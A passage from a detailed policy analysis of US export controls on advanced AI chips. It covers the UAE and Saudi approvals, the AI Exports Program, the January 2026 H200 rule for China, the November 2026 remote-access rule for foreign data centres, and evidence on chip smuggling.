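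Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its announcement did not specify them. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute recommended publicising the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. Other governments would then know what they had to do to get the same treatment.

The institute also defended the deals more broadly. It described the competition with China as a "compute marathon", in which the side with more computing power will have more capable AI, and argued that partnerships in the Gulf add to the American total. This is plausible where American companies run the data centres and electricity shortages would have delayed the use of the same chips at home. It is less convincing for chips that a foreign company owns and controls, because Washington can't count on using them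 or deciding who does.

#### Licence-free chips from July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country from D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. That move alone would have ended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips as BIS was then enforcing it, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted particular buyers.

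| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, but they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply |
| Listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS approves the company |

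The listed American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Exporters still have to follow the controls on military and other dangerous end uses. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, G42 and Core42 can receive only advanced computing items this way, not the military and satellite equipment that the same rule opened to the Emirati government.

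The 6 April 2027 deadline gives Washington some leverage over G42. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, that the company planned to become American, owned by mostly American investors. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controlled G42 at the time.

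BIS cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran among its reasons for the change. Chip access had become a reward for military and diplomatic support, as well as for secure data centres. Supporters can fairly call that a successful use of leverage. It also reduces that leverage, because withdrawing a partner's existing permission is a bigger diplomatic step than delaying a licence. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the same status. The Saudi company Humain therefore gained nothing from the July rule.

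#### Security risks and the Trump family's business ties

Semafor also reports that earlier administrations held back from such a deal because they feared the technology would leak to China. The UAE has close commercial ties with China and is a busy trading hub. The concern about location behind the Diffusion Rule applies here too, because Washington has no legal power over a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

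Sacks replied in 2025 that smuggling was unlikely because a modern Nvidia server rack weighs about two tons, and an inspector can visit the data centre and count the racks. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. These are good answers to the fear that thousands of chips will disappear from a well-known site. But counting racks wouldn't reveal a Chinese company renting the chips over the internet, or someone copying the weights of a model trained on them. Commerce's announcement gave no details of the security terms, which matter most for those two risks.

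Critics also question the motives behind the deals. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family, for a 49% stake. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest and the White House denied any conflict, according to the article that the Hindustan Times reprinted. The investment makes undisclosed security terms harder to defend, because outsiders can't check whether they are strict. It doesn't prove that the family's business influenced the chip decisions, since the UAE had lobbied for access under President Biden and later fought alongside the United States.

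### The American AI Exports Program

Presidents and ministers arranged the Gulf agreements themselves, and the American AI Exports Program is meant to make such deals more routine. President Trump created the program on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, whose stated aims include decreasing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The program applies the argument about standards to whole systems, on the reasoning that a ministry that buys American chips, models and applications together will find it harder to replace any one of them with a Chinese product.

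The Commerce Department announced a call for proposals on 16 March 2026 and accepted them from 1 April to 30 June. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages that could stay on offer to any suitable buyer. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the five layers that each package had to include:

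- AI hardware, such as chips and servers
- systems for moving and labelling data
- AI models
- cybersecurity
- applications for a particular purpose, such as education or healthcare

An American company had to lead each group. Foreign companies could join unless they were Chinese, and no key layer of the package could include Chinese technology. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that Americans also had to own at least 51% of the company responsible for the model.

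For hardware, Commerce would presume that a package had enough American content if at least 51% of its value came from manufacturing in the United States. The test is awkward for a programme built around Nvidia, most of whose chips come from Taiwan. But the 51% figure is only a presumption, so a group that misses it can still try to persuade Commerce in another way.

Applicants also had to name at least one target country or region, identify the foreign competition there and explain how their package would serve the national interest. The Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. According to Mondaq, an application is generally stronger if American involvement could affect the buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology.

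The International Trade Administration (2026) reported in July that it had received 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 groups and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead the groups, with several leading more than one. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

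*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the benefits of selection as introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of export applications and priority when companies seek federal financing. Selection does not bring a customer or an export licence. Faster review could help a lot when BIS has a backlog, but other exporters will probably wait longer unless BIS gets more staff. A second route, due to open on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal and supply only the layers it needs.

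The main doubt is whether the programme changes what foreign buyers choose. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the administration should use it for economic statecraft, not for "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". The Salesforce group's package, for example, consists of cloud services, data management and AI agents, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Federal help may bring it more customers, but many of them might have bought from Salesforce or another American company without that help.

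The application criteria partly address this criticism, because they required groups to identify the foreign competitors they would face. A better test would be how many contracts the groups later win from buyers who were seriously considering a Chinese supplier. The list is only days old, so nobody can count those contracts yet.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China

The argument for selling widely is hardest to make for China, whose buyers the controls were written to stop. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there and AMD its comparable MI325X in return for a 25% payment to the US government, as a legal analysis on JD Supra recounts. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

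BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from its memory.

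| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (must be below 6,500 GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s | No |

The second ceiling matters because TPP is a poor guide to how fast a chip can run a finished model. To write each word or part of a word for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H200, at 4,800 GB/s, can read that amount about 69 times a second, and an H100, at 3,350 GB/s, about 48 times, even though both have the same TPP.

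A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this excludes chips designed only for export. Nvidia therefore can't build a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and H800.

The case for drawing the line here is that American buyers can get much faster chips, so China would always be buying an older generation. But the H200 has more than three times the TPP at which the strictest controls begin, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. How cautious the rule is therefore depends largely on how many chips it lets China buy.

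#### How the 50% cap works

For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the TPP that customers in the United States have received for use there. The count runs from the first American shipment to the date of the licence application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so counting chips gives the same answer.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that American customers have received 400,000 H200s:

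400,000 × 15,832 = 6.33 billion TPP

50% of 6.33 billion = 3.17 billion TPP, or 200,000 H200s

If Nvidia exports all 200,000 and later applies again, the cap depends on how many more American customers have bought in the meantime.

| Application | Total H200s shipped for US use | Limit for China and Macau | Already exported | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
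| Second | 500,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Third | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 |

In the last row, American customers have stopped buying H200s in favour of newer chips, so the limit no longer rises. At the limit, China gets a third of the chips sold in China and America combined. The count excludes chips sold in Europe or the Gulf and those that an American company installs in its data centres abroad.

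The cap stops a company from making a chip mainly for China, but it doesn't keep China's computing power low. The 200,000 H200s in the example equal four times the three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland. A developer running all of them in a single cluster at 40% of peak speed could reach the Diffusion Rule's model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. BIS said its conditions should keep China's capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and the cap does help with that. Sales also depend on Beijing, which can discourage Chinese companies from buying.

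#### Supply and security conditions

An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, including chips of a different model. Nvidia couldn't meet this requirement if selling H200s to China made American customers wait longer for Blackwell chips, even if it had plenty of H200s in stock. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese orders won't take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so this promise is hard to keep whenever its factories are full. Selling existing stock is the easiest way to comply.

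The security conditions concern the Chinese customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the customer's physical security and its checks on its users. It must also list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass on model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. This condition covers some model weights that the Diffusion Rule's control did not, because the new condition has no minimum size and doesn't exempt open models.

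Morgan Lewis saw the conditions on remote users as a departure from BIS's old position on rented computing. It suggested that a wider change might follow, and BIS made that change in November.

Much of the information these conditions require has to come from the Chinese buyer, which weakens them. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications, and Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a customer's signed promise won't protect them if other evidence suggests it is false. This gives Nvidia a strong reason to be careful before it ships the chips but offers much less protection afterwards, because American officials have limited access to data centres in China and the chips can't be recalled.

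#### Laboratory tests and the 25% tariff

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The laboratory chooses the sample and checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links to other chips. It cannot have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The tests guard against a company shipping a better chip under the H200's name, but they don't check who will use the chips.

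The testing requirement also brings the chips into the United States, where the government can tax them. A shipment directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out, so Nvidia has to import the chips and have them tested before exporting them.

The day before the rule took effect, President Trump signed *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on chips in the H200's performance range. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies and several other uses. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders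 narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff applies to chips "not intended for use in the United States".

Companies that import goods and later export them can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund known as drawback. EY (2026) notes that the proclamation rules this out, so the government keeps the duty when the chips are exported to China.

The tariff is close to the 25% share of revenue that Trump had announced, but customs officers apply it to a chip's declared value on import. If, hypothetically, Nvidia declared an H200 at $20,000 and sold it in China for $25,000, the tariff would be $5,000, or 20% of the revenue. The president reserved the option to end or widen the tariff after an update due by 1 July 2026, according to MLex's *US imposes 25 percent tariffs on certain semiconductor chips* (2026).

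#### Is the government selling licences?

Critics object that the government should not trade national security for money. A payment doesn't make the H200 safe to sell to China if the chip is too dangerous, and it is unclear why the government should take a quarter of its value if it is safe. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more licences. It had a precedent in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China.

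Supporters can reply that the payment doesn't replace any of the security conditions, and that BIS and the reviewing agencies, which have disagreed over H200 licences, can still refuse an application. Taxpayers also get a share of profits that depend on government permission. But the charge works against the policy's purpose, which weakens the reply. Nvidia has to raise its price or accept a smaller profit, and a higher price makes a Huawei chip more attractive to the developers whom Lutnick wants to keep on American technology.

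A direct 25% share of export revenue would also have been hard to reconcile with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, or with the Export Control Reform Act, which bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services exporters used.

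A tariff is easier to defend because importers pay it when goods arrive. The Supreme Court has also read Section 232 broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), it let a president use the law to impose licence fees on imported oil.

But the oil in that case was for the American market. The chip tariff exempts most American uses and falls mainly on chips headed abroad, with no refund when they leave. A challenger could argue that it is an export tax collected on import. It is also odd to apply a law about dangerous imports to goods that will stay only long enough for a laboratory test. The administration's best answer is that the tariff is part of a wider effort to reduce dependence on foreign chips, and that its exemptions favour companies that build up the American supply chain.

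The objection is serious. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to raise it because they pay the tariff, but they have little reason to do so because they need BIS to approve their licences.

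## The case for controlling end users and remote access: the November 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule set conditions for shipping H200s to China. A Chinese company could avoid those conditions by renting H200s in another country, where it could also rent faster chips that BIS would not let it buy at all. The November 2026 rule restricts that kind of renting. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, and BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027.

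The rule adds two main licence requirements. One covers chips for any foreign data centre that gives companies from restricted countries a large amount of computing power. The other covers most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS also tightened the conditions under which foundries may make advanced chips for certain foreign designers.

### Licences for data centres with customers from restricted countries

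The data-centre requirement is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on the chips' intended use, wherever they are shipped. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for a company from a restricted country. The 2023 headquarters test determines which companies count. The requirement applies even if the data centre is in a close ally such as Japan, and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for centres run by American companies.

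The control applies to the chips and servers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and to related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), no licence exceptions are available unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case. A Chinese company can still rent a large cluster abroad if BIS approves. BIS can also notify a supplier that it needs a licence for particular shipments BIS considers risky, even if the supplier knows of no restricted customer.

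The requirement continues after the chips arrive. A Japanese company that installs 5,000 H200s for Japanese customers would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company two years later, even if another firm had imported the chips. BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

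Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the control either. Under the EAR's "de minimis" provisions, a foreign-made product with a small enough share of controlled American content is normally outside US control. But anyone who knows that the product will go into a restricted data centre can't rely on those provisions.

### How BIS counts 12 million TPP

The rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as if they were one, because a limit on each building would be easy to avoid by spreading the chips over several. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this includes sites with only a digital connection if they balance workloads between them or replicate data. Two sites 300 kilometres apart would count as one if the operator ran them as a single pool of computing power.

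It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted "companies" receive, while the National Law Review refers to the power provided to "a company". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H200s at the same site, their combined 12.7 million TPP exceeds the limit, but neither firm's share does. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS clarifies the rule.

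A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, for 7,000 in all. It would have trouble training one large model on them, because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. If the company linked the sites itself, they might count as linked data centres, though the ten operators might not find out. Running a finished model is much easier, because each group of chips can answer different users without exchanging data with the others. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing large training runs than to limiting how widely Chinese companies run their models abroad, although the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned about both.

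### The duty to know the data centre's customers

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. It has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships. If the supplier doesn't resolve it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a restricted use.

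These questions cover more than the headquarters test does. An AI company in Singapore might have no parent company but a founder who lives in Beijing and holds most of the voting shares. Because its headquarters are outside the restricted countries, a literal reading would let it rent any number of chips. A supplier would still have to find out about the founder, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

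The rule also covers some customers with no Chinese owner. According to BIS's preamble, a data centre provides computing power "for" a Chinese company if a customer trains models for that company or supplies models to it. If a Singaporean software firm rented 2,000 H200s in a Tokyo data centre to train a model for a Chinese bank, anyone shipping chips there who had reason to know of the arrangement would need a licence.

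The wording on supplying models could apply very broadly. The same Singaporean firm might train a model for the general market and later sell it to one Chinese customer. If BIS applied the rule to that sale, doing so would restore part of the control on model weights that the rule deleted. BIS will need to say how direct the connection between the training and the Chinese customer has to be.

Data-centre operators will often struggle to answer their suppliers' questions because they may not know whom their customers serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information.

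### The deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing customers

A data centre that was already providing computing power above the limit to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can go ahead under the old rules only if they arrive within 30 days.

Operators must have a licence, not just a pending application, by the February deadline. BIS therefore has less than three months to decide the first applications under a new standard, while operators are still working out which of their customers the rule covers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for the transition period.

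An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company planning to expand, because it may be unable to buy the next generation of chips. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose and could decide to keep its Chinese customer.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or videos to show each user. A data centre can provide a Chinese company with any amount of computing power for a commercial recommender system, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

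The exemption matters commercially because Chinese shopping and video apps serve hundreds of millions of people outside China, and the apps respond faster if the computers are near the users. It is also narrow, because the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that also writes product descriptions or generates videos doesn't qualify.

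An operator cannot tell from the chips alone whether a customer is using them only for recommendations, because the same H200s could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. To be confident that its report to BIS was accurate, the operator would need access to technical records, or at least a contractual right to inspect them.

The exemption for recommender systems can be read in two ways when a customer also rents chips for other uses. Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 H200s for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If the exempt chips don't count towards the limit, the remaining 500 come to 7.9 million TPP and need no licence. If the exempt use can't be separated from the customer's other uses, all 1,500 count and the total is 23.7 million. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as covering computing power provided exclusively for recommender systems, which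 favours the first reading. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data centre provides power "only" for such a system, which could support the second.

### The licence requirement for five countries

Before November, a seller already needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil were not in those groups, but BIS has now added them to the requirement by name because it believes chips sent there have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies to shipments of any size, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, so even a single H200 for a Malaysian university needs a licence.

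BIS also reviews these applications case by case. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A buyer's chances therefore depend partly on its government. The exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store products remains available, so server factories in these countries can still receive some chips without a licence.

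The requirement does not apply to recipients that are headquartered in the US or have a US ultimate parent, if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type, TPP and quantity of the chips. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so a shipment made on Monday 30 November must be reported by Tuesday 1 December.

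The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to move them to a less favorable country group.

Holland & Knight lists a sixth country, the UAE, with an exception for approved buyers. Other law firms list only five, as do BIS's summary of the rule and its description of the amendment. The difference probably comes from the July 2026 rule that upgraded the UAE. In that rule, BIS kept the licence requirement for buyers outside an approved list, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that the new regulatory text covered only the less powerful chips in paragraph 3A090.b. For the most powerful chips, BIS only announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement.

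In November BIS rewrote the paragraph that covers those powerful chips. BIS would have had to include the UAE in the new version to keep the July policy in force, which would explain why Holland & Knight saw a new requirement. In practice, UAE buyers are in the same position as in July.

The data-centre control changes what approved buyers in the UAE can do, because their approval doesn't exempt them from end-use controls. G42, for example, would need a licence before renting 800 H200s to a Chinese company. This partly addresses the worry that inspectors could count every rack in Abu Dhabi without learning who was using the chips over the internet.

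### Chips bought "for" a Chinese company

BIS now reads an older licence requirement, the headquarters test, as also applying to some rented computing power. The test covers chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country.

BIS (2026) explained in its guidance of 31 May that the test still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS's May 2025 promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. In the summer of 2025, a supplier could therefore ship H200s to a Malaysian-owned company in Johor without a licence, but needed one to ship them to a Chinese-owned company there.

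The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. It did not say that renting chips to a Chinese company could make an earlier shipment illegal.

In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS said the words "for an entity" have always covered a shipment if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect buyer, or if it was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. BIS calls this a clarification, a word Holland & Knight puts in quotation marks. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

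*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in the National Law Review, criticises this as a retroactive ban on a business that appeared to be legal. BIS has a good case where the Chinese company paid for the chips. If the company bought 1,000 H200s and had them installed in someone else's building, they were "for" that company in any ordinary sense. The same is true of chips in a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant.

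The 50% line is much harder to defend when applied to past conduct. Nobody could have worked out that figure from the words "for an entity", and BIS's published advice was that providing computing power fell outside the EAR. In May 2025 BIS did warn that chips for cloud providers might need a licence, but it tied the warning to training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company that read all of this in 2025 and rented out 60% of its chips to a Chinese shopping site had little reason to think it was breaking the law.

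The issue matters in practice because the government usually has five years to seek civil penalties, so shipments from November 2023 remain open to enforcement until November 2028.

### An example in Japan and Malaysia

Suppose an operator plans a data centre with 5,000 new H200s and wants to rent some of them to a Chinese AI company that is not running a recommender system. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation for 700 chips is:

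700 × 15,832 = 11.1 million TPP

For 800 chips, it is 12.7 million. The limit falls between 757 and 758 chips. The table shows whether the supplier needs a licence to ship the chips to the data centre.

| H200s rented to the Chinese company | TPP | Japanese-owned centre in Japan | Malaysian-owned centre in Malaysia | American-owned centre in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 at one site | 11.1 million | No | Yes | No, but monthly reports |
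| 800 at one site | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 400 at each of two unconnected sites | 6.3 million each | No | Yes | No, but monthly reports |

The Malaysian-owned centre would need a licence for its 5,000 chips even if all its customers were Malaysian. The Chinese customer would matter when BIS reviewed the application. If that customer had 800 chips, the shipment would need authorisation under both new requirements. The American-owned centre has a clear advantage with small Chinese customers, but loses it when the customer has more than 757 chips.

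In Japan, the extra 100 chips have a larger effect than the table shows. The requirement applies to chips going to a data centre that provides too much computing power to restricted companies, even if other customers will use those chips. If the Japanese operator rents out 800 H200s and later orders 1,000 more for a Japanese carmaker, the supplier of the new chips also needs a licence. Many operators may turn down a large Chinese customer to avoid delaying every later order.

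The size of the data centre also matters. If the Japanese centre had only 1,000 H200s, a Chinese company that rented 700 would be using 70% of its computing power. The shipment would need a licence under BIS's reading of "for an entity", even though the 700 chips total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the new limit.

### The argument for controlling rented chips

BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so its preamble is the fullest public statement of their case. There they call the control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. A Chinese AI developer needs the trained model more than the chips. If it trains the model in Malaysia, it can send the weights to Beijing in an afternoon. A control that stops it from buying 5,000 chips but lets it rent them indefinitely does little to slow it.

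The preamble lists dangers that such models could pose, including help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. These dangers do not depend on where the models were trained.

Supporters in Congress share this view. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). The bill would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technologies through cloud services.

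The new rule is also narrower than the Diffusion Rule. For most purchases in countries such as Poland, the supplier only has to get satisfactory answers about the data centre's customers. This is the new rule's main attraction for people who wanted to restrict China without rationing chips to friendly countries.

A defender of wide sales could reply that renting is the safest way to let a Chinese company use American chips, because the operator can cut off a customer in minutes, but no one can recall an H200 once it is in China. Rental income also goes to companies that buy from Nvidia, and a Chinese developer who loses access may turn to Huawei. On this view, controlling remote access would look odd when BIS will consider applications to sell H200s into China itself.

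Supporters have a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Under the new rule, BIS mostly treats large rentals like sales that meet the January conditions, reviewing applications for both case by case. The rule also closes a gap in the January rule, which kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. The point about cutting off customers is stronger, but cutting them off is possible only if someone knows who they are, and a licence requirement is one way to find out.

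Neither side can yet say how strict the control will be. It will mainly be a way to collect information about Chinese customers if BIS approves most applications, but close to a ban on large rentals if BIS refuses most.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. The act does not mention remote access, and BIS had advised that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to the customer. BIS tries to stay within the act by regulating the hardware. Formally, the supplier needs a licence to send chips to a certain kind of data centre, and the operator needs one to change how it uses them.

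This works well for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the exporter knows they will be used to make missiles or chemical weapons. A licence that depends on who will use a data centre applies the same method to a different danger. The shipment of the chips is also plainly an export or reexport.

The argument is weaker when an operator takes on a Chinese customer years after the chips arrived. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user within a country, which helps BIS. But the operator can reply that it is still renting out computing power from the same building. BIS would have to persuade a court that a new customer changes the "end use" of the chips.

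It is hard to see a transfer where customers were already renting on 19 November, because the same company continues to use the same chips for the same purpose. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the required licence would overcome. That may be why BIS warns these operators about future export restrictions. It can refuse to license their next order without proving that the current rental is illegal.

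The Remote Access Security Act would have settled most of this, but it hasn't passed the Senate and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. WilmerHale points out that BIS itself had called for the bill, apparently believing it needed a change in the law, and that Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority. The firm concludes that it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule.

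An unpassed bill is limited evidence that BIS lacks the power. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers that they believe they already have, and the House vote shows that many members wanted the policy. The history could still hurt BIS in court, because since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A judge could compare BIS's old advice with its new position and prefer the old one.

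The doubtful parts of the rule could remain in force for years without a court ruling on them. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the ordinary law under which companies challenge federal rules, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, or wait and defend itself against a penalty. Chip suppliers and cloud companies also need BIS licences for other business, so most of them will probably comply with the doubtful parts.

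### Is the threshold too low?

The Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" and expects more companies to reach it. The warning is fair, because operators may have to examine customers with only a few racks of chips.

The comparison is a misleading measure of strictness, though. The Diffusion Rule's exception was for buyers outside the restricted countries, so Chinese companies could not use it. The new limit applies only to companies from restricted countries and lets them rent up to 757 H200s from a large data centre without anyone asking BIS. Everyone else can rent any number of chips, unless they are using them to train or supply models for a restricted company.

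A better test is what a developer could do with 757 H200s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training V3, its leading model of late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have roughly the H100's processing speed. The same training would take 757 H200s about 3,700 hours, or five months.

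The limit therefore allows a capable developer to do serious work, though probably not to keep up with the largest companies. Raising it to 26.9 million TPP would probably let a Chinese company train a model like V3 in about ten weeks.

The objection gets stronger over time because the limit is fixed while chips improve. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks already exceed it. If BIS leaves the figure unchanged for several years, it will be reviewing rentals that most data-centre operators consider small, which will leave staff less time to review the large ones.

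## Can the controls be enforced? Evidence on smuggling, rented computing and inspection

BIS learns where chips go mostly from sellers and buyers. A country cap achieves little if chips leave the country after BIS has counted them, and a data centre can undermine the limit on rented computing by hiding its customers. Researchers, journalists and prosecutors have tried to find out how often either happens.

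### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*).

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, worked from news reports. They modelled small purchases through resellers and larger ones through cloud companies, and ran the model many times with different values for unknowns such as the size of a typical order. As a rough check, they found 132 offers of controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called that data patchy and probably unreliable. At the central figure, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of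 the training capacity China acquired that year, but the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

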